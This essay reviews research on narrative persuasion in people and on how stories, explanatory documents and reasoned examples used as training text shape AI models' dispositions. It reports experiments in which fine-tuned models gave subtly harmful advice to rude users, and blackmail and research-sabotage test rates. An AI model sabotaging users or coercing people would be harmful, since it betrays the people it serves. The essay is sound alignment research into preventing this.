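Hoeken, Kolthoff and Sanders (2016), in *Story Perspective and Character Similarity as Drivers of Identification of Narrative Persuasion*, compared perspective with similarity. In one study, 120 people, half of them law students, read about a conflict between a lawyer and another person, narrated by one or the other. The other study replaced the lawyer with a family doctor and the law students with medical students. Perspective and field of study both influenced identification, and identification explained how perspective changed attitudes,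 except among readers who felt very similar to the professional's opponent. Van Krieken and Sanders note that Chen, Bell and Taylor's experiment on health messages found similarity more effective than point of view.

People identify slightly more with characters who are similar to them. Huang, Fung and Sun (2024), in *The effect of audience–character similarity on identification with narrative characters*, combined 39 studies with 11,077 participants and found that making a character more similar to the audience raised identification by 0.19 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.28). Similarity in psychological traits seemed to matter more than similarity in objective ones such as age or sex. After the researchers removed three unusually influential results, the effects were 0.28 for psychological traits and 0.11 for objective ones, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

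Individual experiments often find no effect of similarity between reader and protagonist. In one pair of experiments, a protagonist who shared the reader's sex and nationality, or their age and city, produced no more identification or persuasion than one who did not. *Hey, that could be me* reports that a protagonist of similar age increased identification, absorption and willingness to donate among 324 students, but not among 258 older adults. Sharing the protagonist's gender had no such effect.

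The evidence that similarity aids persuasion is weaker still. De Graaf, Sanders and Hoeken (2016), in *Characteristics of narrative interventions and health effects*, concluded from a review that making characters similar to the reader did not look like a promising way to make health stories more effective. Outside fiction, *Shared demographic characteristics do not reliably facilitate persuasion in interpersonal conversations* found no meaningful benefit from shared age, gender or race in eight experiments with 6,139 people.

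Many of these null results may be due to samples too small to detect the effect. Suppose that raising identification by one standard deviation raised agreement with a story by 0.3 standard deviations. Since a similar character raises identification by only 0.19 standard deviations, it would raise agreement by about 0.06 (0.19 × 0.3). An experiment would need more than 8,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

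Researchers may also be changing the wrong kind of similarity. Cohen and Hershman-Shitrit (2017) compared how similar viewers felt to characters with how similar they were on measured traits. The two were mostly unrelated, and only felt similarity correlated with identification. But identification may cause felt similarity rather than result from it.

### Training on stories about helpful people

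*Story Imprinting* (2026), a paper from the research group Truthful AI, tests whether a model's Assistant picks up traits from human characters. The researchers had a model write a dialogue between two people, usually one asking for help and one giving it, and then add narration around it. They turned each story into a chat example in which a user asks for a story, never mentioning the trait under study, and the Assistant writes it. After fine-tuning GPT-4.1 or Kimi-K2.6 on thousands of these stories, they looked for the trait in ordinary conversations.

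The first experiment used stories in which a helper gives good advice on everyday matters such as planning a trip. In some stories, the other person suddenly insults the helper, who stays calm and friendly but from then on gives subtly harmful advice. The researchers trained copies of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, of which 0, 100 or 2,000 contained this sabotage. Another model then played a user who asked the copies about new problems, such as a circuit breaker that kept tripping, and was either polite throughout or rude once.

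After training on 100 sabotage stories, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. With rude users, the rate was 0.3% before training and 0.9% after training on harmless stories alone. Kimi-K2.6's rate rose from 2.6% to 18.6% after 100 sabotage stories and to 59.9% after 2,000.

Some of these cases may not be sabotage, because a model might abandon good advice to placate an angry user. The researchers also used fixed messages in which the insult had nothing to do with the advice. In one, a user mentions an eight-month-old son and later asks whether to stir banana or honey into the boy's oatmeal (honey can cause botulism in infants). On these questions, 100 sabotage stories had almost no effect on GPT-4.1. After 2,000, it recommended the unsafe option to rude users 8.4% to 64.4% of the time, depending on the question. The trait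 clearly transferred, but for GPT-4.1 the claim that 100 stories are enough depends on the looser test.

The second experiment is closer to identification because the trait is a feeling. A helper gives correct advice about spreadsheets, but the narrator describes fingers that pause "as though the mention of ranges had turned the air viscous". The researchers made three sets of 4,000 stories. In one set, the helper's body language suggested that the helper liked spreadsheets and disliked giving emotional support. Another set reversed these preferences, and the third was neutral. Two models checked the narration, and the researchers removed any story that named the preference. They then asked Kimi-K2.6 which of two tasks it would prefer.

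| Training stories | Probability of choosing spreadsheets over emotional support | Probability of choosing logic puzzles over comforting books and films |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral | 43% | 36% |
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The stories contained no logic puzzles or comfort reading, so the model had generalised from spreadsheets to analytical work. It did so mainly after the stories about liking spreadsheets, since 32% is close to the neutral figure. GPT-4.1 showed a similar contrast on spreadsheets (67% against 19%), but neutral stories also made it choose spreadsheets much less often, so its result is better evidence that a liking transfers than that a dislike does.

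### Which characters have the most influence

In the third experiment, the researchers put two kinds of character into the same training data and gave each a different pointless habit. When told not to do something, polite, helpful characters start bringing up bees, and dismissive characters start bringing up crows. Each dataset had 4,000 stories about each kind of character, and the researchers repeated the training with the animals swapped, in case one habit was easier to learn.

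Kimi-K2.6 showed the helpful character's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. The helpful character also had more influence than a sarcastic helper, a saboteur or a peer who works through the problem as an equal. The gap was smallest, at about 30% versus 20%, when the other character was the polite person asking for help. The researchers call this pattern the affinity effect.

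A dismissive character differs from a helpful one in many ways, including how much they say, so it's hard to tell which difference mattered. The fourth experiment was stricter, using stories in which the helper owned something like a mug or sweatshirt with a university's name on it. The researchers left the name blank and later filled in either an elite university, such as Yale or MIT, or a less prestigious one, such as Wichita State. The habits this time were references to otters or octopuses. Two versions of the dataset contained the same stories with the universities switched.

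GPT-4.1 showed the elite helpers' habit in 49.6% of conversations and the other helpers' habit in 21.7%. Kimi-K2.6 showed a similar gap under two training settings, but almost no gap under a third setting with a higher learning rate (26.5% against 23.3%).

The researchers also replaced the habits with moral views. In 6,000 stories, one character argues for prioritizing either future generations or people alive today, and another asks questions and sometimes pushes back. Afterwards, GPT-4.1 answered open questions about these priorities and chose between invented charities.

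| Training stories | Answers favouring the future | Probability of choosing the future-focused charity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 16.3% |
| Universities assigned at random | 27.5% | 69.2% |
| Elite characters favour the future | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Elite characters favour the present | 21.1% | 44.8% |

Elite characters had more influence on both measures. But the probability of choosing the future-focused charity rose from 16.3% to 69.2% even when both views had equal numbers of stories and universities were assigned at random. Something in the stories shifted the choice of charity regardless of who was arguing. Because these stories consist largely of explicit argument, they provide little evidence about whether story or argument has more effect.

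### How little story the effect needed

The stories in *Story Imprinting*, which the researchers acknowledge lack a clear plot, averaged 500 to 1,000 words. Few people would find thousands of conversations about trip planning and spreadsheets engrossing, so the traits did not need an absorbing story to transfer.

In further university experiments, richer narration did not consistently widen the gap between elite and other helpers. The researchers compared sparse and rich narration around the same dialogues. Rich narration added scenery and body language, which raised the average length from under 600 words to about 1,000. The gap grew from 22 to 28 points for otters and octopuses, but shrank from 25 to 3 for dolphins and elephants and from 14 to 6 for bees and crows. The gap is only an indirect measure of whether a more absorbing story works better, because richer narration could strengthen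 both characters' influence equally.

In most of these experiments, the model learned to produce the stories as the Assistant's replies, which made the Assistant their author. This could have tied the characters to the Assistant more closely than reading the stories would. To test this, the researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, a model without post-training, on the stories about rival characters as plain documents. They then prompted it with example dialogues to play either a helpful assistant or an irritable friend named Fred. The assistant persona showed the helpful character's habit more often in all five pairings. Fred showed more of the sarcastic and dismissive characters' habits.

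So the affinity effect doesn't depend on the chat format. But it became much weaker when the researchers mixed the stories with text resembling ordinary pretraining data, as they would normally appear in training. Stories about people may matter even in that setting. The paper cites a 2023 study by Grosse and colleagues that estimated which pretraining documents had most influenced an AI assistant's statement that it did not want to be shut down. One of the most influential was about a human struggling to survive in a desert.

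*Story Imprinting* has no expository condition, such as a model trained on essays stating that good advisers turn harmful when someone insults them, so the results can't show that stories were better than essays or even that story form was necessary. Plain statements can change behaviour too. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many rewordings of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When a prompt told the model to play Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

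### Sharing a feeling or matching a pattern

A reader who identifies with an insulted helper feels something of the insult. The researchers behind *Story Imprinting* offer a different explanation for models. As a model processes a story, its internal state represents, among other things, what kind of character is speaking and what has just happened to them. Training links the state just after the insult to the sabotage that follows:

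state after the insult in a story → sabotage

state after the insult in a chat → sabotage, if the two states are similar enough

A language model may be in much the same state when a calm expert has just been insulted, whether the expert is a character in a story or the Assistant in a chat. The important factor here is how much a character and the Assistant share, whereas in the earlier toy model it was how much of the learning different genres shared.

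This explanation fits the first experiment better than identification does, because the narrator of those stories stayed neutral and did not describe anyone's thoughts. It also fits what happened when the researchers changed the persona after training. When they gave models trained on rival characters a system prompt telling the Assistant to be dismissive or sarcastic, the Assistant mostly showed the rival's habit. The model had therefore learned both habits, and the persona it was playing during the test determined which one appeared. Identification is supposed to happen during reading, and the theory gives no reason to expect readers to switch to the other character's habits when their mood changes later.

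In another version, the rival helper was sarcastic, used numbered lists and ended every reply with a sentence in French. A prompt that asked for lists and French but ruled out sarcasm still made the rival's habit the more common one, so even superficial resemblance was enough. Numbered lists are a good clue to which character's pattern applies, though they give little reason to share that character's feelings.

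The spreadsheet experiment is harder to interpret because the stories conveyed the helper's attitude and the Assistant's choices changed to match. The paper cites work by Sofroniew and colleagues, who found patterns of internal activity that represent emotions in stories about people and showed that the same patterns could shift the Assistant's preferences. A model may therefore use the same representation for a character's reluctance and for its own choices as the Assistant. Among these results, this comes closest to the emotional side of identification, though it doesn't require the model to feel reluctant.

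### Why human characters challenge the persona selection model

Marks and colleagues propose a broader account of how training changes the Assistant. In their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them as the Assistant. To predict how training a model to answer a message *x* with a reply *y* will change the Assistant, they ask, "What sort of character would say *y* in response to *x*?" The training should make the Assistant more like that character.

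One can write this as Bayes' rule:

*P*(character | *x*, *y*) = *P*(*y* | *x*, character) × *P*(character | *x*) / *P*(*y* | *x*)

If a model initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the Assistant is malicious, one reply can change that estimate a lot. In this example, with invented numbers, a malicious assistant would slip a security flaw into a user's code 60% of the time, and an honest one would do so by mistake 2% of the time. One flawed reply then raises the chance of malice to 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.0198), or about 23%. This could explain why models trained to write insecure code sometimes start expressing a wish to harm people. If the user asks for insecure code, honest assistants will write it too, so the reply is no longer evidence of malice, and training on such requests does not cause the broader misalignment.

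Training on the stories produced sabotage, even though a story written on request should be just as uninformative about whether an assistant is malicious. Kind and malicious assistants would both write a story about two people if a user asked for one, so the chance of malice should stay near 1%.

The Assistant harmed only rude users, and it brought up bees in response to the word "don't", which no familiar type of character does. A defender could reply that an assistant looks a little more sinister when it puts sabotage in a story without being asked, but that explains neither behavior. The explanation also doesn't work for DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, where the stories were plain documents with no assistant as their author.

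This conflicts much more with the rule for predicting what training does than with the idea that the Assistant is one character among many. Marks and colleagues themselves recommend training on stories about admirable AI characters because they expect the Assistant to draw on characters like itself. *Story Imprinting* suggests that these characters need not be AI systems. In preliminary tests, stories about AI characters had no significantly greater effect than stories about people. This agrees with *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), which places a model's internal representation of the Assistant close to those of helpful professionals. If a model groups the Assistant with such people, it can apply what it learns about them to the Assistant without inferring anything about who wrote the story.

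### Whether research on readers would have predicted this

Identification research would have predicted that characters who resemble the Assistant influence it more, but it gives no reason to expect the large gaps in these experiments. In that research, similarity has a small effect on identification and often no detectable effect on persuasion. The sizes aren't directly comparable, since the effect on identification is a difference in questionnaire scores and the gaps here are differences in how often a model mentions bees.

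The university result is harder to reconcile with the human evidence. Readers are least affected by similarity in incidental facts about a character's background, and the universities played no part in the stories. One might have predicted the result from wishful identification, because readers want to resemble intelligent characters. The researchers suggest instead that the Assistant, as a technical expert, may have more in common with people from such universities, or that post-training improved performance by making the Assistant more like them. They add that ChatGPT often answers "MIT" when a user asks where it would have studied.

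Perspective would make a better test than similarity, because the two explanations predict different results when it changes. Researchers could retell the same dialogues from the perspective of the person asking for help. If identification is responsible, the helper should lose influence, as characters do with human readers when a story is told from someone else's perspective. If the model is matching patterns, the retelling should matter little as long as the helper's behaviour stays the same.

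For now, identification research deserves only a little credit for getting the direction right, because nearly any theory of learning predicts that a lesson carries over best to similar cases. A spam filter also works best on messages like those in its training data, and that can be explained without identification.

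## Fiction, explanation and stated reasons compared as training text

A developer who wants to train on characters that resemble the Assistant can write stories about them. Other options include documents that explain how an AI should behave and examples in which an AI acts well and gives its reasons. Several research groups compared such texts in 2026, and two of them got seemingly opposite results for fiction. The texts usually differed in subject, length or similarity to the test as well as in genre, and these other differences may explain much of what the groups found.

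### Removing and adding documents about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* describes models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch. Each model received 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining, and only the material about AI differed between models. The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the dilemmas from published texts on AI safety, 2,671 from articles and similar sources and 1,503 from textbooks.

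The researchers filtered most discussion of AI out of one model's training data, along with negative portrayals of intelligent machines such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They trained two other models on the unfiltered data plus machine-written documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents described AI systems in situations like those in the article dilemmas, behaving badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers created no documents for the textbook dilemmas, to test whether the effects carried over. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

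| Training data | Article dilemmas | Textbook dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% might only mean that the model guessed more often. The better evidence of harm comes from a model that received the documents about misaligned AI only during midtraining. It chose the misaligned action in 67% of article dilemmas and 60% of textbook dilemmas, well above chance. Guessing can't explain the fall to 9% and 6% either.

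But these results don't show whether fiction or non-fiction had more influence. The added documents mixed research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plot summaries. The filter also removed safety research together with text about evil robots. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) used the same six kinds of documents, so its overall results can't separate the genres either. The documents about aligned AI also explained why the AI had rejected the other option, so even the science fiction could contain an explicit reason.

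### Short scenario documents against long fiction

An appendix to *Alignment Pretraining* compares fiction with other text. The researchers started from filtered data and added one of three sets of documents during midtraining. The average lengths below are the reported number of tokens divided by the number of documents.

| Documents | Average length | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario documents | About 700 tokens | An AI makes the right choice in a high-stakes situation like those in the test |
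| Rewritten classics | About 169,000 tokens | Public-domain fiction with a good AI added, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion |
| Stories about a special entity | About 12,000 tokens | A virtuous being follows constitutional principles in varied places, periods and conflicts |

The scenario documents did much better than either kind of fiction. The filtered model chose the misaligned action in 2.3% of article dilemmas with these documents and 31% without them. The paper describes its results for fiction as negative.

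The result from the third set of documents looks like an exception, but it doesn't show that the stories helped. In these documents, the researchers used a special marker in place of the good character's name, and they later told the model that it was this character. The model then misbehaved less than the one trained on unfiltered data. But it had trained on filtered data, and filtering alone lowered the misbehavior rate from 45% to 31%.

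Most people would find these stories more absorbing than 700 tokens of dense prose about AI policy. In an online discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, a member of the research team called the stories "beautiful" and recommended reading some. But this appeal evidently didn't make them good training text.

The team favors the explanation that the stories contained too little information about how an AI should behave. The rewritten classics totaled about 880 million tokens. If one token in 20 described the AI's conduct, 44 million tokens would cover the subject. A 500-million-token set of scenario documents, all about the AI's conduct, would contain about 11 times as much.

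A commenter in the same discussion suspected another explanation, that the scenario documents were closer to the test. The textbook dilemmas partly answer this objection, because the misalignment rate on them fell to 0.8% even though the researchers had written no documents for them. But both sets of dilemmas involve AI systems that could deceive people or seize power, so a scenario document written for one set has much more in common with the other than *Huckleberry Finn* does. The fictional situations were also usually less serious, and the researchers suggest that their models may have been too small to apply lessons from such situations to high-stakes decisions.

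Length may have mattered too. During midtraining, the models could process at most 16,384 tokens at once, about a tenth of an average rewritten classic, so they could never process one of these plots in full. But most of the stories about the special entity would have fit within that limit, and those stories also did badly.

Research on people predicts a small advantage for stories over non-narrative messages with the same content. The fiction and the direct documents compared here had very different content, so the result doesn't contradict that prediction. It shows that training on a large amount of fiction can have less effect than training on short, direct documents.

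Novels teach a model some things that reference works don't. In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) trained two copies of BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, on 2 billion words each. One copy learned only from Wikipedia, and the other from text that was three quarters Wikipedia and one quarter novels.

On new Wikipedia articles, the copy trained partly on novels did slightly worse overall, filling in 63% of the missing words correctly compared with 65% for the Wikipedia copy. But it was better at a few dozen words, including "you", "she", "could", "know" and "want". When the two copies generated their own text, the Wikipedia copy wrote about elections and hit singles, while about half of the other copy's sentences contained dialogue. Roland and So conclude that novels mainly teach a model to create characters who talk, think and respond to one another.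 The experiment tested word prediction and not dispositions, so it doesn't show whether novels can shape the Assistant's character, though a developer who wants to do that might find the conclusion encouraging.

### Anthropic's stories about well-behaved AI

Kutasov and colleagues had more success with fiction. They took a pretrained model and trained it on 14 million tokens of plainly fictional stories, then on ordinary chat examples. In the stories, an AI acted in line with Claude's constitution, but the plots weren't about blackmail or the other situations in the tests. This model misbehaved significantly less than one trained without the stories. The stories amounted to less than a twentieth of the smaller fiction set in *Alignment Pretraining*.

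The two results are compatible because the comparisons were different. Anthropic compared stories with no stories, whereas the *Alignment Pretraining* appendix compared stories with other documents about good behaviour. In research on people, too, stories look more effective when the control group receives no message. Anthropic's prompt also put the AI's conduct at the centre by asking for stories about a superintelligent AI that embodies the constitution, while the good character in the *Alignment Pretraining* stories often had a minor part in a larger plot.

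Kutasov and colleagues then combined fiction with documents about the constitution. One mixture of more than 300 million tokens lowered the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. Another, which emphasised stories, lowered it from 65% to 19%, the result Anthropic publicised. These results don't show that the stories caused the difference between 25% and 19%, because the mixtures may have differed in other ways and the first also contained some fiction.

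A third experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of stories. The researchers added about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, to their existing documents. Misbehaviour on the blackmail test and similar ones fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, so a rate of 30% would have dropped to between 10% and 23%.

However, the models with the extra stories also trained on more text, and Kutasov and colleagues found that the blackmail rate kept falling as the set of constitution documents grew to 350 million tokens. A fairer comparison would have given the other models 30 million more tokens of constitution documents. If the existing documents came to about 300 million tokens, the stories made the total only a tenth larger. That increase might explain a reduction in the blackmail rate by a factor of 1.3, but probably not by a factor of 3. The stories therefore seem to have helped, though perhaps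 by adding variety. Kutasov and colleagues report that more varied training text generally worked better, so another new kind of document might have helped as much.

The instructions for writing the constitution documents asked for a range of tones, including neutral and critical ones, so these documents were not simply arguments for good behaviour either. The most effective documents imitated ordinary web text or discussed the constitution in an open-ended way, like a student's report on their country's constitution. Documents that just described an AI following the constitution were less effective. Kutasov and colleagues think open discussion lets a model explore the details, and that the variety of formats also helped.

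Open discussion may have an advantage simply because it tends to cover more cases and consequences than a bare description. A psychologist might instead suggest that it provokes less reactance than a set of instructions, but a model has no opportunity to react during document training.

### Whether science fiction caused the blackmail

Training a model on stories about well-behaved AI can reduce blackmail even if stories about misbehaving AI did not cause it. Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail has three parts: a return to pretraining habits, a test mistaken for a dramatic story, and expectations from science fiction. The evidence is strongest for the first. Misbehaviour fell when Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on suitable documents, even though they left its later chat training unchanged. Misbehaviour also fell during reward-based training, so that training is less likely to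 have caused the problem.

The researchers tested whether the model was stepping outside its usual character by changing the AI's name in a research-sabotage scenario. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had improved the behaviour of "Claude" more than that of AI characters in general. But the model still misbehaved quite often when the AI was called Claude, and changing the name can't show where the model learned how other AI systems behave. It might have learned that from novels, news reports, forum arguments or research papers about deceptive AI.

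Blaming science fiction for the blackmail is an inference, and Kutasov and colleagues present it as one. Their stories reduced blackmail, but that adds little support because the constitution documents reduced it too. If a remedy had to resemble the cause, the documents' success would be an equal reason to blame non-fiction.

Researchers could test the claim by filtering science fiction about AI out of one model's pretraining data and non-fiction about AI out of another's. If science fiction is the cause, the first model should be less misaligned than the second, after adjusting for how much text each filter removed. *Alignment Pretraining* gives some reason to expect filtering to have an effect, since its combined filter lowered misalignment by 14 points on the article dilemmas, but it doesn't show which part of the filter was responsible.

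Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026), in *The Storyteller in the Model*, make the broader claim that models absorb dramatic conventions such as conflict and resolution from human writing generally. They suggest that long conversations may drift towards these patterns. Their paper reviews other people's research and contains no experiment. They acknowledge that post-training changes models so much that a finished model's behaviour is difficult to attribute to storytelling in its pretraining data.

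### Good conduct with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether having an AI explain its good behaviour helps. This experiment used example conversations instead of documents, so it compares two ways of showing the same conduct rather than stories with essays.

Researchers wrote situations in which an AI has a strong goal and could achieve it by doing something unethical, such as sabotaging a rival system. They kept only answers in which the AI didn't take that option. They collected one set without extra instructions, and for another they told the model to think carefully about its role, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training but kept the resulting answers, which contained more explicit ethical reasoning.

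In another set, the user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice. In one example, a security specialist for a power grid asks whether automated defences should have more freedom to act without human approval. The AI discusses an earlier blackout and ways to speed up approval, and says that the people responsible for the grid should set the limit.

The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average misalignment rate on tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

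| Training examples | Amount | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No additional examples | None | 22% |
| The AI avoids the unethical option | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The AI also reasons about ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same kind of reasoning, in a larger set | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

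The first two sets of examples showed the same kind of good conduct in the same kind of situation, but adding more ethical reasoning made a large difference. The result was similar when the researchers cut each set to 8,000 conversations. The advice examples had about a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set and worked as well, although the AI giving the advice never faced temptation itself.

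Some of the less effective examples also gave reasons. In one, the AI refuses to sabotage a rival that diagnoses faults in ships because doing so would compromise its own integrity. The more effective examples gave more attention to the ethical problem, while some of the less effective ones ignored the unethical option. The additional instructions also promoted values such as openness and respect for human decisions, so the benefit may have come partly from those values and partly from the amount of explanation.

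### Whether this resembles argument quality in people

Strong arguments persuade people more than weak ones do, so we might expect reasons to matter in training text too. But experiments on argument quality compare good and bad reasons for the same conclusion, while Anthropic mainly compared more reasoning with less.

Another of its tests comes closer to measuring quality. Claude produced the advice examples by writing an answer and then revising it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers left out the revision, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Both versions answered the same questions and could include reasons, so the quality of the answer seems to have mattered a great deal. But "quality" here meant agreement with the constitution. Revision could make an answer more cautious or more respectful of human authority without strengthening its arguments.

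Researchers could test argument strength directly by keeping the AI's decision the same and changing only its reasons. The AI would refuse to blackmail an executive in every training example, but in one set because it is wrong to coerce people, and in the other because the executive's name has an odd number of letters. If only the decision matters, both sets should reduce blackmail equally. If the second set does worse, that wouldn't prove that the model weighs arguments as a reader does, because the coercion argument also applies to many more situations than the one about letters.

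That difference in scope may explain much of Anthropic's result. "Do not alter this diagnostic system" is a narrow lesson, but "do not deceive the people you work for" also applies to blackmail and false accusations. On this view, reasons help because the model learns from them which features of a situation should affect its decision.

The persona selection model suggests another explanation. A plain refusal reveals little about the character who refuses, since even an unscrupulous one may behave well most of the time. In an invented example, honest and unscrupulous characters are equally likely at first, and an honest one avoids the unethical option 98% of the time and an unscrupulous one 78%. Seeing one such choice raises the probability of honesty from 50% to only 56%. If an honest character gives a detailed ethical objection 60% of the time and an unscrupulous one 10%, seeing one such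 objection raises the probability from 50% to 86%. An explanation could therefore change how a model represents the Assistant more than the same action without one. *Story Imprinting* found effects that this account doesn't predict, but those came from stories about other people, whereas the Assistant speaks in its own voice in Anthropic's examples.

The training may also have changed what the model writes before it acts. In Anthropic's examples from the blackmail test, a model without this training calls blackmail an "ethical gray area" and then favours using the executive's affair. After training on the advice examples, it lists five options and rejects blackmail because it violates privacy and coerces someone. If the written objections cause the better decision, the training should help less when the model has to act immediately. It would then be more like teaching a person to stop and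 think than persuading them with an argument.

These results also don't cleanly separate stories from arguments. Kutasov and colleagues added stories partly because a narrator can describe a character's reasons and inner life along with its actions. The AI characters in their stories think through decisions and deal with self-criticism. Such a story contains an argument, so its success can't be attributed to the story form alone. An essay can likewise contain elements of a story, such as a particular decision and its consequences.

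### Explained values and ambiguous examples

According to *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (McDougall, Conmy and Nanda, 2026), Anthropic's *Model Spec Midtraining* found that models can generalise better from later chat examples when the earlier documents teach the reasons for specific behaviours as well as the behaviours. McDougall and colleagues followed that approach with Gemini 3 Flash, a much more capable model, to see how well it would instil good character traits. They report that the later chat examples effectively instilled the traits, including in unfamiliar situations.

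Documents can influence later learning because examples are often ambiguous. An employee who always picks the cheapest supplier may want to save money, or may be following a rule that happens to favour that supplier. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built a test around this ambiguity in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. Their models worked as clerks in an invented world, assigning trading voyages to crews. A clerk could choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter whose rules covered skill, specialties and how recently a crew had worked, but never mentioned price.

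The researchers trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents in which AI clerks were motivated either by the charter or by profit. They then gave the models 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same crew, and tested them on voyages for which the motives required different crews. The model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the one that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. A third model, trained on unrelated documents, followed the charter 37% of the time and chose the cheapest crew 55% of the time.

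The documents therefore strongly influenced how the model interpreted identical examples. They were memos, blog posts and similar texts, which don't need an absorbing plot. Psychologists could run a similar experiment by giving people an explanation before showing them some ambiguous behaviour, but transportation theory would be of little use.

### Worked examples against general description

Half of the documents in this experiment contained worked examples, and the other half described the rules and their purpose more generally. Baines and colleagues tested replacing all the worked examples with the same amount of general description. They used the smaller Gemma 3 12B and 50 million tokens of documents.

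| Documents before the ambiguous examples | Followed the charter |
|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 22% |
| Charter documents, half with worked examples | 65% |
| Charter documents, general description only | 37% |

General description raised the rate by 15 points, but the mixture with worked examples raised it by 43. This comparison is better controlled than the ones involving fiction, because both sets of documents had the same amount of text and covered the same rules. One published pair is two company memos about correcting mistakes in crew assignments, written for the same audience. The first says that a crew whose voyages have been deferred more often should win a certain kind of tie, and explains why clerks should check this. The second describes how an operator mistakenly tried to assign a crew called Foxstar, compares the records of four crews and reports that a supervisor gave the voyage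 to Pearltide.

The second memo has some features of a story, since people act in sequence and one event causes another. But it has little emotion or imagery, and few readers would become absorbed in it. Its advantage probably comes from showing how particular facts about the crews lead to a particular choice, which the test also requires. A textbook exercise could do the same without any narrative.

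The general memo includes a short example comparing a crew that has three deferrals with a crew that has one. The researchers classified documents by the instructions given to the model that wrote them, so other documents classified as general may also contain small examples. If so, the experiment may underestimate the difference between general description and worked examples.

Worked examples made little difference when the documents promoted profit. The model chose the cheapest crew 81% of the time with them and 79% without them, compared with 69% after unrelated text. A general description may have been enough because "choose the cheapest crew" is much simpler than a charter with seven rules for comparing crews. The model also already preferred cheap crews, which left less room for an increase.

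In another experiment, Baines and colleagues trained models on documents about all seven rules, then gave them clear examples of only five. On the other two rules, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained on unrelated documents. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains were smaller for both models when the documents described those two rules without worked examples.

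These findings can be reconciled with Anthropic's conclusion that reasons matter more than actions, because the experiments differed. Anthropic added reasons to examples of good conduct, while Baines and colleagues removed examples and kept the explanations. Kutasov and colleagues themselves say that teaching principles and demonstrating behaviour together seems to work best. The subject matter also differed. A model that understands why deception is wrong can work out how to behave in many new situations, but a clerk who understands why a charter should be fair can't work out from that whether deferrals come before registry rank.

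The experiment supports the idea that stories may sometimes do better than essays because they show concrete decisions, not because of absorption. If so, an essay that works through cases should do about as well, and a story that is mostly atmosphere should do worse.

### Changing one feature of a text at a time

Researchers can separate these possibilities by rewriting the same documents. Slocum and colleagues did this for false facts, starting with poor documents that contradicted the background story, supported the claim only vaguely and contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as a placeholder where a name should be. They asked Claude to improve particular features while changing as little else as possible.

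Belief in the claim depended more on consistency and on how directly the documents supported it than on how realistic they looked. Replacing technical language with everyday language also had little effect. The importance of direct support is a problem for stories that leave their message unstated. An unstated message may be less open to a human reader's objections, but it could be harder for a model to learn in training.

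That result concerns facts, and dispositions may be different. The spreadsheet experiment in *Story Imprinting* kept the dialogue fixed while changing the narration, and the helper's body language was enough to change the Assistant's preferences. A story can therefore influence a disposition indirectly, although a plain statement of the same preference might have worked better.

A direct test could use the hospital scheduling program that finds a damaging letter about an administrator on the night the program is to be replaced. Researchers would write four documents about the program's decision, then four for each of several hundred other situations.

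| | Reasons included | Reasons left out |
|---|---|---|
| **Story** | The program finds the letter, considers using it and decides that coercion would be wrong | The program finds the letter, closes it and finishes its work |
| **Report** | An analyst describes the decision and explains why coercion would have been wrong | An analyst describes the decision without judging it |

All four documents would give the same number of tokens to the program's conduct. Each model would train on only one type and then face dilemmas that appear in none of the documents. If *m* is the misalignment rate, the average benefit of story form is

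½ × [(*m*(report, reasons) − *m*(story, reasons)) + (*m*(report, no reasons) − *m*(story, no reasons))]

and the average benefit of reasons is

½ × [(*m*(story, no reasons) − *m*(story, reasons)) + (*m*(report, no reasons) − *m*(report, reasons))]

Suppose the rates are 10% for stories with reasons and 18% for stories without, and 12% for reports with reasons and 20% for reports without. Story form would lower the rate by 2 percentage points, and reasons would lower it by 8. Training a fifth model on the same stories with their sentences shuffled would test whether anything resembling absorption contributed.

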